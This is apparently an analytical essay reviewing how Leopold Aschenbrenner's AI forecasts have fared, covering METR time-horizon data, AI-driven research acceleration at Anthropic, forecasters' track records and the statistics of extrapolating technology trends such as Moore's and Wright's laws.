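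He also wrote that by 2025 or 2026 AI systems would "outpace many college graduates". *Retrospective Book Review* agreed that they had done so on homework and exams, citing gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but found the claim ambiguous for other tasks. In mathematics, AI systems have since moved well past graduate level. OpenAI says its model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems. Nobody can settle the broader claim, because Aschenbrenner did not say how many graduates he meant or what work they would do.

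How well agents have done depends heavily on the kind of work. In 2025 *Retrospective Book Review* found that agents mostly failed at tasks on the internet. By late 2026 METR's 50 per cent time horizon for the best models was about one working week. Aschenbrenner had estimated that a working week would take 3 OOMs more thinking than GPT-4 could manage. The horizon METR measured rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 hours, a factor of 600, or 2.8 OOMs. If horizons kept growing tenfold a year, they would reach about three working months by the end of 2027.

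But METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. Naam compares such projections with data on real work inside OpenAI, where the length of tasks that models handled with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Four months is a short period, and staff may give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down the measured success rate. Still, a remote worker also has to handle vague tasks, so in that respect OpenAI's data are a better test of the essay's claim than METR's chart.

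### Reasoning, which the chart left out

Much of the gain in ability came from more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute for each answer, none of which the main chart plotted. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI abilities began to improve faster at around the time of these changes. The changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This fits the idea that the new training produced large gains in some kinds of work and smaller ones elsewhere.

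OpenAI notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. A chart of base models would therefore not show that improvement, even if every point on it were exact.

*Retrospective Book Review* asked whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the expected jump came entirely from unhobbling. He would deserve a good deal of credit, because his text gave unhobbling about as much weight as compute or algorithms. It also described models that would think for much longer, a few months before OpenAI released the first one. But a reader who used only the main chart would have been right about abilities partly by luck, because fast progress in reasoning offset slow progress in base models. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* judges that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning complicates the addition that gives 5 OOMs.

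The mix of causes also affects what happens next. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that if the boost from reinforcement learning ended soon, it would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposing view on the cost of running models, judging by its title. If OpenAI's data are right, the return to fast progress in pretraining makes a general slowdown less likely for now.

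### How other forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have good records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, as did Todd, although he had explicitly extended existing trends. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

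The *AI 2027* scenario was among the forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions with what happened and found progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The result depends on the averaging method. Grouping predictions by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75 and a median of 84. By July 2026 they had raised their overall estimate to about 75 per cent. They were grading their own scenario, although they published a result that made it look too fast.

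### Can AI do an AI researcher's job?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on automating AI research in September 2026. OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and choose what to study, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that ran for four to eight hours. Anthropic said Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Those figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. At both companies, people still do essential parts of the job Aschenbrenner expected AI to take over.

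After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending on 29 October, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

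The estimate changes with the data and the method:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

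The last two rows come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

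The evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that AI is the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, Anthropic removed the breakdown of progress between compute, data and algorithms from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

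A sustained doubling of the pace is not yet established. METR has only about a year of data showing faster growth, and its index covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic's safety policy uses a large acceleration of research as a threshold for early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by mid-July.

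In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if the answers are accurate, the company may have sped up less than its individual employees, because experiments still take time and compute. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and does not yet make the most important contributions itself, though METR saw signs that this could change soon.

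Aschenbrenner thought that millions of automated researchers could compress ten years of algorithmic progress into one. A doubling is far less than that, as expected before those researchers exist, but it supports his claim that AI would begin to speed up its own development.

Several forecasters moved close to his date after METR's report, as Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and his colleagues now also think it will probably arrive that year. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50 per cent. METR's finding was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's revision, so these forecasts do not independently confirm it.

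The 2024 extrapolations also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown. If the companies follow his advice, Aschenbrenner's date could pass without AGI even if he is right about how many OOMs it requires.

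## When is it reasonable to trust a trendline?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner advised readers to "trust the trendline", and several of his trends have held up fairly well since 2024. The advice rests on an argument that people make about many technologies: the trend has been regular for years, the people who predicted its end were wrong, and nobody has proved that any particular obstacle will stop it now. On this argument, people who expect a break have the burden of proof, and until they meet it, everyone else should assume that the line will continue.

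A chart can show whether a trend has been regular, but only for the period it covers. OpenAI's 2018 trendline for training compute had been regular for five years when growth slowed, and by GPT-4 the extrapolated line was more than 4,000 times too high. The rest of the argument needs evidence from outside the chart.

### People who expected too little

The essay's best example of sceptics being wrong involves MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI models would reach on four tests by the end of June 2022.

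| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9 per cent, and the forecasters did not expect a score above 50 per cent until 2025. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent intervals.

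Aschenbrenner concludes from such cases that "you should never bet against deep learning". That is different advice from trusting a trendline, which would not have helped with MATH. The test's creators had used a trendline themselves when they wrote that bigger budgets and models would be impractical "if scaling trends continue", and that progress would probably need new algorithms. The jump to 50 per cent came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If Google had published it a day later, the best score by the deadline would have been about 7 per cent, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

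Some forecasters did better the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several sets of forecasts for June 2023, when the best MATH score was 69.6 per cent. That was close to the middle of his forecast, and the public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did overall. Superforecasters did worse. In the first round of a 2022 tournament, they had given about a one in twenty chance to a MATH score above 55 per cent in 2024.

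Expert panels have continued to underestimate AI test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, so the gap is less dramatic than it sounds. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the leading models before it had solved three between them.

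The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast METR's 80 per cent time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That was METR's original long-run rate, but the forecast was low because the line had become steeper.

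Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey of predictions for 2025 in which the combined forecast was about right on test scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue.

### From test scores to AGI

Someone who underestimates an AI's test score may still be right about when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project asked its participants when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task. Those who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate on the questions about 2025 as those who expected it later, so a year of results gave no reason to trust one group's date over the other's.

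The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. If they have underestimated all progress as they did on METR's chart, and it is twice as fast as they think, their 24-year wait would shrink to 12 years and the date would move to 2038. That is still eleven years after Aschenbrenner's date. Their definition of AGI is also much more demanding than his, since it requires AI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

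The sceptics' record also depends on which predictions people remember. Aschenbrenner reproduced the MATH forecast, the most dramatic of Steinhardt's four. In the same contest, models did worse than expected at recognising altered images, so a sceptic would have been right about that forecast.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, calls Aschenbrenner's account of deep learning's record misleading. He argues that deep learning had not overcome every problem, because the field had struggled for years with invented facts, shortages of data and poor reasoning about unfamiliar situations. One of his examples was the ARC puzzles, on which the best model had scored 43 per cent by July 2024, while people averaged 84. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified scores above 97 per cent on that version. But models still invent facts, which he considered a serious obstacle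 to using them as independent researchers.

Neither side can establish how often AI trends break by collecting anecdotes. A fair count requires predictions that people wrote down in advance, including the dull ones. There are too few of those about AI, though other technologies have longer records.

### How well have simple extrapolations done?

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on cost data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. One rule was a general version of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by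 a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, developed Moore's law into a model that also estimates how wrong its forecasts will be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and nₜ is a random shock. In a forecast from an ordinary trendline, the effect of a bad year is temporary and the cost returns to the line. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. If a quantity has fallen to half the level of its old line, the forecaster should extend the trend from that lower point and not expect the quantity to catch up. Farmer and Lafond found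 that this method gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. If K is the size of a typical yearly shock, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the second bracket comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K from the same data. The square root of the whole expression gives the typical error as a multiple of K:

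| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes | 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Farmer and Lafond tested this with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The real squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. To allow for this, they added one number to the model, the same for every technology. The predicted errors then matched the real ones well at almost every horizon. They chose that number to fit the errors, but a single number could easily have failed to fit twenty horizons at once. Trends sometimes broke in their data, but not so often or so badly that forecasting became useless.

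The choice of technologies makes these results look somewhat better than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This was reasonable for a study of technologies that improve, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. For decades, experts' forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

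### What this implies for four years

The table applies Farmer and Lafond's adjusted formula to four of their technologies, using the full record for each. The ranges cover two standard deviations on either side of the forecast, or about 95 per cent of outcomes.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Cost after four years, compared with 1 at the start | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.67 | 0.29 to 1.5 |
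| DRAM memory chips | 36% | 0.17 | 0.02 to 1.3 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.5 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.03 | 0.0002 to 4.8 |

Even for transistors, which have one of the most famous trends in technology, the four-year range runs from a twofold to a 27-fold fall in cost. The range for DNA sequencing is so wide partly because its record covers only 13 years. But Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster generally have larger shocks. This matters for AI because its trends are steeper than any in their data.

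Nobody seems to have run the same test on effective compute, so any figure for it is a rough analogy. Suppose effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, its shocks are as large relative to its growth as the transistor's, and the forecaster has about 15 years of data. The four-year forecast is then 4 OOMs with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which gives growth about a two in three chance of falling between 2.6 and 5.4 OOMs. Aschenbrenner's range of 3 to 6 OOMs is about equally wide, so growth could easily fall outside it even if the underlying trend never changed.

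The true uncertainty is probably larger. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, and they noted that production seems more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. Training compute resembles production in that it depends on how much companies spend.

Their own example was solar energy, which had grown by 42.5 per cent a year for three decades. If that rate continued, they calculated, solar would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. In an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, solar panels would supply 16 per cent of electricity, which is only part of total energy, in 2050. On the trendline, solar would have supplied about 8 per cent of all energy by 2024. It actually supplied about 7 per cent of electricity that year, and a much smaller share of energy. The trendline was far too steep, but solar's share of electricity was already more than two-fifths of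 the agency's figure for 2050.

### Plain lines or models of causes?

Defenders of simple extrapolation say that adding causes to a forecast often makes it worse, and Nagy and colleagues found some support for this. One of the six rules they tested, proposed by Nordhaus, combined time with cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the main comparison. Another rule with an extra variable did worse than the simpler ones over long periods. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that Wright's law, which includes production as a possible cause, forecast only slightly better than Moore's. When one made a large error, the other usually did too.

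The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially as well. Suppose that cumulative production doubles every two years and cost halves every four. A forecaster can say that cost halves every four years, or that it halves each time production quadruples, and both statements fit the data. If production then slows and takes four years to double, the next halving is four years away under the first statement but eight years away under the second. The forecaster could not have told from the past data which was right. AI forecasters are in a similar position, because compute, spending and the number of researchers have risen together.

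In a discussion of METR's chart, one defender of plain extrapolation guessed that anyone who in 1990 had based a forecast of Moore's law on the chip industry's spending would have done badly. In his rough fit to data up to 2010, the calendar year tracked progress slightly better than cumulative investment did, and much better than yearly spending. Someone asked why a moderate fall in investment would not bend the trend if a massive one would break it. The defender replied that many influences push in both directions, since some things get harder over time while better chips may help engineers design the next ones. He guessed that these influences usually cancel out unless they are very large. He accepted that after 2010, when investment slowed, it would probably have been the better guide.

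Forecasters who list obstacles can also miss solutions that are still far from practical. By 1986, researchers had demonstrated an early form of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips. Few forecasters in 1990 would have guessed when it would be ready for factories.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, defended extrapolation in September 2025. He compared people who thought AI had stalled with those who dismissed Covid in early 2020, when case numbers were small but doubling quickly. He extended METR's trendline and predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. At a 50 per cent success rate, he was right months early, since METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. At an 80 per cent success rate, the best result METR had published by May was 3.1 hours.

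Critics reply that past success does not explain why the next step should work. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that no known regularity guarantees that larger models will keep gaining new abilities. Kannegieter examined specific obstacles, including the shortage of training text. He said Aschenbrenner offered little more than faith that researchers would find a way round it. He asked, for example, how developers could know that artificial data resembled the real world without real data to compare it with.

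This criticism has merit, because a line fitted to past values does not show when money, electricity or text is running out. But people who reason from causes have made large mistakes too. Kannegieter stated flatly that language models cannot reason, and Cotra's detailed model used a rate of algorithmic progress that was much too slow. For forecasts of the next year or two, the evidence favours simply extending the line. Over longer periods, a forecaster also needs to work out how long whatever drives the trend can keep growing.

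### When people work to keep the line straight

In a 2019 essay, Scott Alexander asked whether straight lines on graphs only describe progress or also help cause it. Around 1980, engineers developed a way to print finer circuits with excimer lasers, but the Moore's law trendline stayed straight, so someone looking only at the chart could conclude that the invention had made no difference. Alexander was most satisfied by the explanation that chip companies treated the line as a target. If one technique improved quickly, they could relax elsewhere, and if progress fell behind, they spent more until it recovered.

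A trend that people work to maintain is less vulnerable to small obstacles than it looks, because people respond to them, but it also gives less warning of a large one. A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees as the weather gets colder, until the boiler reaches full power. Before then, the temperature record doesn't show how much power the boiler has left. Similarly, a company's rising spending can keep a trend going even as the company approaches a limit on its compute.

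Belief in a trendline can also help fund its continuation. Kannegieter noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecast. If enough investors bet on the forecast, AI companies can afford the clusters it requires. But belief can sustain a trend this way only in things that people can aim at directly. A company can decide to buy ten times as many chips or train a model to do well on a particular test, but it can't get a model that does an AI researcher's job just by deciding to. If it concentrates on tests, scores may stay on trend while other abilities fall behind.

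### Who has to prove what?

Kannegieter wants stronger evidence from Aschenbrenner because a forecast of AGI within three years could be used to justify drastic policies, such as nationalising AI laboratories or banning some large models. Their severity is a good reason to be cautious about those policies, but it does not make the forecast less likely. A government that waited for proof of AGI would also have no time left to prepare for it.

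Sceptics can be right to expect a trend to break even if they can't prove that it will or name the cause. Suppose a trend has a one in ten chance of breaking in any given year. Each year, the best guess is that it will continue, but the chance that it lasts four years is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, and the chance that it lasts ten is only 35 per cent. Someone who expects a break within ten years would probably be right.

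Asking each side for a probability is therefore more useful than deciding who carries the burden of proof. It is fair to ask what will stop a trend when someone insists it will end next year, and just as fair to ask for reasons when someone says it will last a decade or that it leads to AGI.

### When extending the line is justified

The forecast should be short compared with the record, and the record should start at the last clear change of slope. In Farmer and Lafond's original formula, half of the expected squared error comes from misestimating the slope when the forecast is as long as the record, but only a fifth does when the forecast is a quarter as long. If forecasts are limited to a quarter of the record, the faster growth in AI abilities since early 2024 supports a forecast of about eight months, while a 15-year record supports one of almost four years.

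The quantity should be measurable, so that people can tell when it departs from the trend. Training compute qualifies when companies publish enough for outsiders to estimate it, but they have mostly stopped doing so. Effective compute is a weaker case, because estimates of its algorithmic part now differ so widely that almost any outcome would fit one of them.

The forecaster should also know what has been driving the trend and check that enough of it remains. This is often possible for the next year or two, since companies order chips and build power supplies well in advance. A ten-year forecast usually has to assume that somebody will find new money or invent a new method.

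Finally, the conclusion should be about the quantity on the chart. METR's line is a reasonable basis for forecasting next year's time horizon on METR's tasks. Schrittwieser also predicted that a model would match human experts in many industries by the end of 2026, and he based that on GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. GDPval leaves out much of what those professionals do, but unlike a chart of software tasks, it measures something about their jobs.
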